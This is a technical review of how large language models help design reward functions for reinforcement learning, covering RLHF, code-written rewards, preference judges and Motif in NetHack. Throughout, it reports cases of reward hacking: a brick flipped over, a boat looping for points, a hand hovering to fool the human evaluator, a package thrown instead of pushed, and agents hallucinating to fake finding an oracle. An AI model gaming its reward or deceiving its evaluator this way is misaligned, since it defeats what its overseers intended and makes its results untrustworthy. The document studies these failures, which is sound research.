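# Learning Reward Functions with Large Language Models

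## Reward functions, reward models and where a language model comes in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program receives a number, the reward, for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to produce programs that play Go and video games, robots that walk and handle objects, and chatbots that follow instructions. In each case someone had to supply a reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards, and people find it hard to write one that rewards the behaviour they want. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can also write code and, in some versions, interpret images. They can help people produce reward functions in several ways.

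### A cup and a shelf

When a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, the program that controls the arm is the agent. The state of the world at each step includes the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, and whether the fingers touch it. The agent chooses an action, such as a small turn of each motor, and a new state follows. One run from start to finish, say 100 steps, is an episode. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

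The reward function gives a number to each state, action or episode, and the total over an episode is the return. Most formal treatments also make later rewards count for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return with a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. As Yu and colleagues point out, the environment already fixes the states, the actions and how actions change the state. But the designer has to devise the reward.

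The most faithful reward for the cup is 1 when it stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. But an arm that moves at random will almost never put a cup on a shelf, so it receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) shows this on a very similar task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Training made no progress when only the finished stack was rewarded. The usual remedy is shaping, which means giving smaller rewards along the way. With rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1.0 for stacking it, the arm learned to grasp but got no further. It learned the whole task only after the reward also included terms that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and the brick neared its target.

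With the same numbers, the arm in the cup task would receive 0.25 for every step on which it holds the cup off the table, and 1.0 for placing it on the shelf, which ends the episode. Without discounting, an arm that grasps the cup at step 20 and shelves it at step 40 collects 20 × 0.25 + 1 = 6. An arm that grasps the cup at step 20 and holds it until step 100 collects 80 × 0.25 = 20. Training will favour holding the cup over shelving it, although both rewards look sensible. A related failure occurred in the Lego experiments, where the agent did not stack because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

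In a controlled study, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*) found that experts make such mistakes because they tend to judge how good each state and action is by itself, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

A program also needs a measurable test for "holding the brick", and the Lego experimenters used height. Their table of rewards describes a brick 3 cm above the table as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is also in the air when the brick lies upside down, so the arm learned to flip the brick over. Their post gives the impression that more height earned more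 reward, but the reward was a fixed amount above the 3 cm line, as a reply to a reader under the post's forum copy explains. A cup would allow the same trick, because its base is well clear of the table when it stands on its rim. A fuller rule for the bricks, Krakovna and colleagues write, would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two bricks to line up, and it is easy to miss one such condition.

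A proxy reward is the reward that training actually optimises, as opposed to what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while failing at what it stands for. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by April 2020, including a boat in a racing game that circled forever through the same green blocks because each block gave a small reward. Potential-based shaping rules out this kind of loop by assigning a value to every state and adding only the discounted change in that value to the reward. A lap that ends where it began therefore gains nothing extra, and the best policy stays the same. This shaping does not fix errors in the main reward. Those errors matter more as algorithms get better, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would have missed.

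### Learning the reward from comparisons

Most people can recognise a well-placed cup even if they could not write a rule for placing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that uses such judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts reward where no exact rule exists. The method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, the system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person gives each pair a preference label, marking which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The third refits the reward model to all the labels gathered so far.

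Researchers collect comparisons rather than scores because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and everyone's scores drifted during training as the policy's output changed.

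A comparison contains no number, though, and the reward model has to produce one. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one outcome:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the predicted reward summed over clip A, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. If the reward model gives clip A a total of 1.2 and clip B a total of 0.2, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73 times in 100.

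Fitting then means making the predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and fitting would lower A's reward relative to B's until B's was higher. For a tie, Christiano and colleagues count half of each loss, which gives 0.81 here. This loss would be lowest, at 0.69, if the two rewards were equal.

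The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Liu makes this point about this whole family of methods in the course notes *Reward Learning*. Practitioners set the zero point by convention, usually by shifting the rewards so that some reference set averages zero.

The formula also rests on an assumption about how people choose. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by assuming that a person perceives each outcome's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly Bradley-Terry. Real raters fit this imperfectly. Under the plain formula, a reward difference of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000 of a "wrong" choice, yet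 people misclick and lose attention at a steady rate however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. A deeper limit is that one number per outcome puts all outcomes in a single order. If the labels go in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of rewards can satisfy them. In a demonstration of such a circular ordering in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), an agent with a single reward per state failed to learn, while one with a reward for relative improvement succeeded.

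Within those limits, the method worked surprisingly well. On simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human labels came close to training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each. The method matched or beat training on the true reward in some games, but on Qbert the agent never passed the first level. The backflip result is more telling, because nobody had a reward function for that task. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

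The method also failed in ways that recur throughout this subject. When the researchers collected labels only at the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of what mattered in Pong, and the agent played endless volleys, avoiding losing points but never scoring. Fresh labels on the agent's current behaviour fix this problem, but they don't help if the person labelling is mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task in which the agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which looked to the human evaluator like a grasp.

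### The same method for language models

Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to text. The policy was now a language model, GPT-2, and people picked the best of four continuations or summaries. They added a part that has stayed in use ever since, a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's output, ρ the language model before training and π the policy being trained. If training has made an answer 20 times more likely and β is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3 from the answer's reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Most papers call it the KL penalty.

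The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the text people labeled. Without it, a policy rewarded for cheerful text produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". The size of β matters too. Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If two answers start out equally likely and have the earlier rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A smaller β also magnifies any error in the reward model.

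The penalty preserves fluency, as Ziegler and colleagues found by accident. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty while they slept. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text, but in natural English.

The full procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from the rankings with the loss given above. OpenAI then trained the policy against that reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with a drift penalty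 at every token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, which limits how well any reward model can predict their choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations instead of comparisons to find a reward function under which the expert's recorded behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, as Yu and colleagues note, so each method needs a further principle for choosing among them.

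### Reward as code

A language model can also write the reward function itself. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the parts of a simulator's source code that define its states and actions, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward programs. Their system trained a policy on each, measured the policies with a separate task score, and described in text how the task score and each term of the best candidate's reward had changed during training. GPT-4 used these statistics to write 16 revisions of the best program, and the process ran for five rounds. When the researchers sent back only the task score, performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Across 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to two-handed manipulation, the resulting rewards matched or beat expert researchers' rewards on 24 (83%).

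The program can only refer to quantities that the simulator exposes, such as the exact position of every fingertip. In a real kitchen, these quantities aren't available unless somebody installs sensors. Simulation also has to be fast. Five rounds of 16 candidates require training 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times for each task, on a simulator that runs on graphics chips and speeds up training by as much as a thousandfold. The 83% therefore compares the winner of a long search with existing rewards that the experimenters used unchanged. It is good evidence about the quality of the final reward, but it doesn't measure the computation needed to find it. The method also needs a task score, so somebody must already be able to measure success. Where no score existed, Ma and colleagues let a person type comments in place of the statistics. A simulated humanoid learned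 to run this way, somewhat more slowly, and most of 20 people who watched the videos preferred its gait.

### Other jobs, and their common form

Writing code is one job among several. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, puts them into a common form with two steps:

z = M(x, e, D), then r = C(z, e)

The model M receives a description of the task x, information about the environment e, and any data D, such as recordings or earlier results. It produces an artifact z, which need not be a number. A second step C, which the review calls grounding, turns the artifact into a reward that a computer can evaluate during training. In *Eureka*, the artifact is a program, and grounding only requires running it in the simulator. In other methods, grounding can take more work than producing the artifact.

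| Job for the model | Artifact | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Write code | A reward program | The simulator runs it on every state |
| Score | A number or verdict on a state or episode | Training uses it directly, or fits a reward model to many scores |
| Compare | A preference label | A reward model learns from the labels by Bradley-Terry |
| Measure similarity | Numerical codes for an image and a written goal | The closeness of the two codes is the reward |
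| Propose goals | Subgoals in words | A detector pays out when the agent reaches one |
| Name relevant features | A list, such as the cup's tilt and height | Demonstrations or rankings set the weights |
| Question people | Questions, with people's answers | The answers narrow down the candidate rewards |
| Grade against criteria | A verdict on each line of a rubric, a weighted list of written criteria | A weighted sum |

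For the jobs that involve images the model is usually a vision-language model, one that takes pictures or video together with text.

The jobs differ in how often the large model has to run. One of the earliest systems in the review, by Kwon and colleagues, had a GPT model judge an agent's behaviour directly. This suited aims that are hard to put into a formula, such as fairness in a negotiation, but the model had to run throughout training, and someone had to describe the behaviour in text. When the large model makes comparisons instead, it runs only during a labelling stage, and a small reward model then takes over. Naming features requires even less use of the large model. The review describes one such system, ELEMENTAL, which uses language to identify the relevant features and visual demonstrations to determine how much each one matters.

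Every approach in the table can also lose some of the intended meaning between the two steps. "Keep the object stable" is clear English, but in a simulator it might mean small changes in orientation, steady contact force, little visible motion, or some mixture. A model that writes code may misread an axis or pick the wrong variable, much as the human designers of the Lego reward picked the wrong point on the brick. A model that looks at pictures may misjudge what they show. The review notes that a vision-language model easily recognises a cup on a table but has far more difficulty telling stable support from a momentary touch. A hand beside a cup can look almost the same as a hand gripping it firmly, and the robot's success in our shelf task depends on the difference.

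### Robots and games, or the language model itself

In most of these systems, the language model is separate from the agent. It helps build a reward from which a robot controller or game player learns. In RLHF, by contrast, the language model is the agent. As Liu explains, the state is then the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the answer does. The reward often arrives only at that point, so the training algorithm has to determine which of several hundred tokens contributed to it.

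The review leaves out work whose purpose is to train language models. The mathematics there is hardly different. Liu treats AI feedback, in which a model supplies the labels that people would otherwise give, as the same algorithm with a different source of labels, and how those labels compare with people's is an empirical question. The practical differences are larger. A judge, meaning a model whose verdicts serve as reward or as labels, can read the whole of a written answer, but in the cup task it gets only a few camera frames, which don't show the weight of the cup or the grip of the fingers. *RoboReward* (2026) reports tests in which current vision-language models were far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at judging images or text. A high score on a benchmark for judging chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence that the same model can judge correctly whether the cup is on the shelf.

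## Choosing what to ask the model for

How well a model can judge the cup depends on both what it can see and what it is asked. Since 2023, several groups have tested scores, comparisons, similarity and code against one another. Their results agree on some points and conflict on others, partly because the tests gave the methods different inputs.

### Asking for a score

The simplest approach is to ask the model to judge what the agent just did. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a prompt with four parts: a task description, the user's account of the behaviour they wanted, a text record of the episode, and a question asking whether the record fitted the account. A short program looked for "Yes" or "No" in the reply and passed 1 or 0 to the agent as its reward. If GPT-3 replied in any other form, training skipped the episode.

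The first of three tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, neither player gets anything. Kwon and colleagues simulated users with different preferences, such as one who rejects any offer below 30% of the money. The prompt contained either ten past decisions marked as good or bad, or a single one with a short explanation, but it never stated the user's rule. With one explained example the rewards stayed accurate, but without the explanation accuracy fell by about 32%.

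For simple two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt contained no examples and only named an aim, such as equal rewards or the greatest total welfare. The longest test was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, which could last up to 100 steps. The user wanted a particular negotiating style, such as stubborn or versatile, and conveyed it with three sample negotiations. The baseline for the two-player games was GPT-3 with no stated aim, while in the other tests it was a small network trained on the same examples.

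| Game | GPT-3's rewards correct | Agent trained on them | Agent trained on the baseline's rewards | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the agents did better than GPT-3's rewards, which they learned from, because an agent needs to find only one right outcome, while GPT-3 got credit only if it named no wrong outcomes.

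The baselines are weak because a network can learn very little about stubbornness from three negotiations. Kwon and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds more to match GPT-3. The table is therefore better evidence of how little the user has to supply than of how GPT-3 would compare with a well-trained classifier. A small pilot study is more persuasive because nobody had a formula for the right answer. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, and some invented their own, such as "polite". They marked three sample negotiations and later rated the resulting agent 3.7 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the opposite marks.

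One of the method's two drawbacks is that every judgement needs a model call. Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so in the one-step games they asked about all 50 offers and every outcome in advance and reused the answers. That works only when there are few distinct cases. In the later experiments described below, a robot-arm run lasts 500,000 steps, and scoring each step would take as many calls. Scoring only the end of each episode needs far fewer calls, but it brings back the sparse reward that the arm could not learn from.

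The other difficulty is putting behaviour into text. Kwon and colleagues wrote a separate program to do this for each game. This was easy for a negotiation, where the moves are already close to words. For the cup, somebody would have to decide in advance whether to report its tilt, its height or the contact with each finger, and a model cannot penalise a spill that the record leaves out. Vision-language models remove this step, but they have to interpret the picture correctly.

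### Four requests under the same conditions

The broadest early comparison is by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They turned language models into rewards in four ways:

- **Direct score.** The model rated an observation from 0 to 5, and the agent received the rating.
- **Comparison.** The model picked which of two observations showed more progress, or neither. A reward model then learned from these labels by Bradley-Terry.
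- **Similarity.** The reward was the closeness between the embeddings, or numerical codes, of the observation and the written goal.
- **Code.** The model wrote a reward program, as in *Eureka*.

Klissarov and colleagues tried each approach on short web-page tasks from the MiniWob-Hard benchmark, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and MetaWorld tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, knock a ball into a goal or sweep an object into a hole. Llama 3 judged the three text settings, and PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model, judged images of the robot tasks. The embeddings came from a small text encoder or, for images, from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. The agents received no reward from the environment, and every result was averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds.

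Asking the model for comparisons was the only approach that produced a useful reward in all four settings. Direct scores did almost as well as comparisons on the web tasks, where episodes are short and vary little, but did much worse in NetHack. Similarity did worst overall.

The results for code depended on what the program could read. On the robot tasks, GPT-4o's code reached 0% success when it had only camera images, and 79% when the prompt also included an expert demonstration. With readable positions instead, it reached 5%, or 76% if the prompt added background knowledge about the environment. Llama 3's code reached only 10% even with that background knowledge. Using comparisons from the much smaller PaliGemma gave 72% success without a demonstration or background knowledge.

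Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose actions directly, without a reward. It performed about as well as the comparison-trained agents on the web tasks but poorly elsewhere, which suggests that these models are better at recognising progress than at choosing actions that produce it.

Even so, a judge has to recognize what is happening in the scene. On the sweeping task, PaliGemma's comparisons led to only 15% success. PaliGemma was also poor at predicting captions for images of the task, which suggested that it could not recognize what they showed. Klissarov and colleagues therefore briefly fine-tuned it on images that GPT-4o had captioned. About 100 captioned images were enough for a large gain in the agent's success, and PaliGemma lost little of its general ability. When a judge fails on an unusual-looking task, a small amount of fine-tuning is worth trying before changing the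 whole method.

The win for comparisons is hard to interpret because the experiment changed both the question and the processing of the answers. The comparison-trained agents learned from a reward model fitted to many labels, which averages out some of a judge's random mistakes, while the other agents received the direct scores raw. On the robot tasks, the question hardly changed, because the "comparison" prompt asked the same yes-or-no question about each image in turn. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of related methods, gives another reason for caution. It cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which simpler uses of a language model's labels, such as training a classifier on them, performed surprisingly well.

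Newer evidence suggests that how the model is asked does matter. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found that language models were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each one separately. The gap was larger for the stronger judge, so better models may not close it. One plausible reason for the gap is that scales are coarse. On a scale from 0 to 5, a cup 10 cm from the shelf and a cup 5 cm from it may both get a 3, and the agent then gets no reward for moving the cup closer.

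Comparisons can also be unreliable. Yu's judge performed close to chance when both outcomes were failures of nearly the same quality, and an untrained agent produces mostly such pairs. In a landing task, agents trained on the judge's comparisons learned to respect a requirement that the hand-written reward omitted, but they landed far less often than agents trained on error-free comparisons.

A comparison also records only which outcome is better, not by how much. In Yu's example, a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble wins 90% of comparisons, but it earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Yu's method trains the agent directly on how often an action wins, so the agent would choose the gamble.

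### Newer models and a different order

Later work supports only part of the 2024 ranking. Comparisons still do better than scores, and image similarity still comes last, but code now does better than comparisons on many robot tasks.

The closest match to the earlier experiment is in *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026). They ran existing methods of each kind on seven MetaWorld tasks and three tasks with cloth, rope and water, using newer models than Klissarov and colleagues had. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the comparisons and ratings. The last three columns give total reward per episode, so higher is better.

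| Request | Method | Mean success, seven robot-arm tasks | Fold cloth | Straighten rope | Carry water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Eureka | 75.5% | −0.19 | 16.2 | −38.8 |
| Code, revised after human comments | Text2Reward | 74.2% | −0.22 | 17.4 | −43.7 |
| Comparison of two images | RL-VLM-F | 56.8% | −0.12 | 17.9 | −36.4 |
| Rating, such as "bad" or "good" | ERL-VLM | 37.0% | −0.22 | 18.1 | −202.4 |
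| Similarity of image and goal | CLIP Score | 4.8% | −0.52 | 15.0 | −299.4 |
| Code and comparisons together | CoRe | 99.0% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 |

Comparisons and ratings are the fairest pair in the table because both methods used the same judge, collected about 5,000 labels for each robot-arm task, and fitted a reward model to them. This removes most of the complication in the 2024 experiment. Comparisons still did better on average, although on a button-pressing task ratings reached 33% and comparisons 0%.

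Code did best on the rigid objects, and comparisons did best on the cloth, the rope and the water. That makes sense, because a few numbers can describe where a hammer is but not the shape of a crumpled cloth. CoRe's reward programs for folding could refer only to the positions of the cloth's four corners.

The test of code against comparisons is much less even. Eureka and Text2Reward had the environment's source code, and Text2Reward also received comments from a person. Eureka's search relies on a task score, which Klissarov and colleagues had withheld from every method. The comparison judge had only pictures and a one-line task description. Ni and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in those pictures to focus the judge on the objects. An arm reaching for a button then looks the same as an arm doing nothing, which may partly explain the 0% on button pressing. Every figure averages just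 three runs, so one failed run can move a result by 33 points.

A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise averaged 69.6% on the seven arm tasks, more than comparisons did. It failed completely on inserting a peg, where an untrained arm almost never succeeds, and on hammering it led the arm to strike the nail with the handle. This reward is still worth trying before any language model if the environment can check success and the agent sometimes succeeds by chance.

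Absolute success rates are not comparable across papers. *VLM-AR3L* reports 100% success for the comparison method RL-VLM-F on three tasks where Ni and colleagues measured 80% (ball), 58% (sweeping) and 100% (drawer). Klissarov and colleagues report 15% for sweeping with comparisons. CLIP similarity reached 100%, 67% and 33% on the same three tasks in *VLM-AR3L*, but almost nothing in the tests by Ni and colleagues. One difference is that *VLM-AR3L* reports the best policy saved during training, whereas Ni and colleagues report the final one. Picking the best policy requires a way to measure success, and it hides any collapse late in training.

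### Combining code with comparisons

Ni and colleagues avoid the choice by adding two rewards together, one written as a program and one learned from preference labels. GPT-4.1 mini writes candidate programs, and the system keeps the one that agrees most often with the judge's labels. Checking a program against stored labels requires no training, unlike Eureka's search. A reward model then learns from the same labels to supply what the program misses. The judge compares short videos instead of single images, and also estimates how far each frame is from the goal.

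On the seven arm tasks, the code part alone averaged 83%, the comparison part alone 59%, and the two together 99%. The combination used 500 labels per task, while RL-VLM-F used 5,000. Part of this reduction comes from comparing videos instead of images. When Gemini expressed a preference, it was right about 73% of the time for images and 77% for videos. It also expressed a preference more often for videos.

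The result should be discounted somewhat for two reasons. The judge received pictures of the start and the finished task, which the image-comparison method did not. The system also used task success to guide an initial search for a reward program before training, so it still needs a success check.

Ni and colleagues also tested, only on the hammer task, whether a stronger model would make the combination unnecessary. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the code part from 54.0% to 54.7% at nine times the cost. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the comparison part from 49% to 63% at six times the cost. The combination reached about 98% with the cheaper models.

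Stronger models can write very good reward code when the simulator's state is readable. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks and got 87% success, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. But the trained policy may complete a task in the wrong way. When the task was to push a package gently to a target, a simulated humanoid threw it there. The numerical feedback in Eureka's search could not distinguish a throw from a push.

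Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 watch videos of the trained policies, describe what was wrong, and revise the code. On the package task, the humanoid soon succeeded every time, at first by leaning its torso on the box. Over further rounds, its score for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. GPT-4.1 gave those scores, so they are subject to that model's errors.

Similarity can also work better than it has with images. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in five text environments, including household chores and online shopping. Their error measure is 0 when the predicted reward tracks true progress exactly and about 0.71 when the two are unrelated. Similarity between the raw text and the goal had an error of 0.57, and direct scores from a language model had an error of 0.32. They then used a language model to break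 each situation into objects and attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table", and a small encoder to match these with the attributes in the goal. This reduced the error to 0.30, slightly better than direct scores overall, though direct scores were still better in two of the five environments. This version loses the main advantage of similarity, because a large model has to run at every step. Shen and colleagues tested it on prediction and planning but did not train agents on it.

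### Matching the request to the environment

The choice therefore depends first on what the environment provides. In a fast simulator with readable state and a success check, it makes sense to try code first, and somebody should watch videos of the resulting behavior. If progress is visible but hard to express in variables, comparisons are likely to work better. Direct scores suit short episodes that need few judgements, as in Kwon and colleagues' negotiations. The counts below come from the experiments in this section, except for the 80 programs, which come from the original *Eureka* search.

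| Request | What the environment must offer | Number of model calls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, used directly | A text record or picture of whatever the model scores | One per judgement; 500,000 to score every step of a robot-arm run | Small improvements get the same score |
| Scores, used to fit a reward model | Pictures or text for a sample of states | About 750 to 4,900 ratings per task | Coarse ratings do not show which steps helped |
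| Comparison | Pairs of observations in which progress is visible | About 500 to 5,000 labels per task | Near-guessing between similar failures; a judge that misreads the scene |
| Similarity | Observations that resemble the goal more as the agent gets closer | No calls to a large model, but a smaller encoder runs on every observation | The closeness does not follow progress |
| Code | Readable state, fast simulation and a measure of success | 20 to 80 programs, then none while the final policy trains | Success by the wrong behaviour, such as throwing the package |
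| Code and comparisons together | Definitions of the state variables, pictures, and a success measure for the first search | About 20 programs and 150 to 500 labels | A weak judge spoils both parts, since its labels also select the code |

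## Training a reward model on a language model's comparisons

Comparisons only need a judge that can recognise progress, so they suit many tasks for which nobody can write good reward code. The procedure is short:

1. Collect observations of an agent's behaviour, such as camera frames of the arm and the cup.
2. Put them in pairs, in a form the judge can read: text captions, images or short recordings.
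3. Ask the judge which of the two is closer to the goal, and let it answer "neither".
4. Fit a small reward model to the answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Train the policy on the reward model's output.

The "neither" option keeps guesses out of the data when both observations show nearly the same failure, as in most pairs from an untrained arm.

Without the small reward model, the language model would have to judge every state the agent reaches. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) give figures that show how slow this would be in the dungeon game NetHack. Their agent took 2 billion steps in about 20 hours. In that time, Llama 3.1 8B, running on its own graphics card, judged about 810,000 of the game's messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. At that speed, judging every step would take about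 five and a half years. A small network trained on the judgments can score every step. Running and training it during play slowed the game only from about 32,000 steps a second to 26,000.

### Motif in NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) was the first to make this work in a game as large as NetHack. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects objects and fights monsters, and a full game can take tens of thousands of steps. On 10% to 20% of screens the game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" Motif uses these messages as captions, so nobody has to write a program that describes the state in words.

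The messages came from an ordinary agent that was learning to maximise the game score. In each of ten training runs, Klissarov and colleagues saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, up to a billion. They drew 500,000 pairs from about 10 million observations. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2 70B to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then answer 1, 2 or "None", which counted as a tie. The prompt also included a hint to prefer killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs.

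The reward model was a small network that read only the message. Its output, r, went through one more formula before it reached the agent:

reward = r / N³ if r is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold removes the lower half of the rewards, which Klissarov and colleagues expected to be mostly noise from the judge's mistakes. The drawback is that the messages the judge preferred least, including one that appears when the player is about to attack a peaceful character, get the same reward of 0 as everything else in the lower half.

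Dividing by N³ means the agent gains little by repeating a message. If a message has a reward of 0.9, the agent receives 0.9 the first time, 0.9/8 = 0.11 the second time and 0.9/27 = 0.033 the third time. The total never exceeds 1.09, however often the agent repeats the message, so it cannot keep collecting reward from one message as the racing boat did from its green blocks. Motif failed without this division. The judge favoured messages about weapons and armour, and the agent looped endlessly trying to use these items, though it had no action for doing so.

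Motif's reward is intrinsic, meaning that it helps an agent explore or learn and is separate from the reward for the task. Agents trained on it alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on the sum of the two did better still. This may be because agents trained on the score rushed down the stairs for quick points and met monsters they were too weak to fight, while Motif's agents stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The judge also favoured messages such as "The door opens.", which tend to come before progress, so the agent received reward before it scored points. Klissarov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2024 comparison of request types, where picking up a key earned reward well before the agent reached its goal.

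One difference between the agents was in preference rather than skill. A NetHack player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained on the intrinsic reward, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

The result is slightly less surprising than it sounds, because the game score played a part. The judge compared messages from an agent trained on the score, and the hint in the prompt mentioned things that raise the score. Without the hint, agents still played well, but clearly worse than with it.

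Motif also made progress on tasks with very rare rewards. Some of these tasks gave the agent 50 points for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, and nothing before that. Agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents that also received a widely used bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. Nobody had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif's agents, trained on the intrinsic reward plus the 50 points, succeeded about 30% of the time.

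### How much the judge and the prompt matter

Agents performed better when larger models judged. On the task of reaching level three, success rose from Llama 2 7B to 13B to 70B, and only the 70B model's labels led agents to the oracle with any consistency. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8B and 70B versions on the score and oracle tasks. A judge probably needs enough knowledge of the game to interpret a one-line message, and extra size adds little after that. An easy way to check for this knowledge in advance is to ask the model about the game. When Klissarov and colleagues asked an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, what NetHack was, it described the game as a first-person shooter.

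A few words in the judge's prompt can change what the agent tries to do. Klissarov and colleagues added instructions to prefer gold, descending or combat, relabelled the same pairs, and trained a new agent on each set of labels. Compared with an agent trained on labels from a prompt that stated no preference, the gold agent collected 106% more gold, the descending agent made 17% more descents, and the combat agent killed 150% more monsters. The judge applied the instructions literally, and one of the messages that rose most under the combat prompt was a request to confirm an attack on the player's own little dog.

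### The hallucinated oracle

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how their agents found the oracle, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. They had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and do not attack it, even if it attacks.
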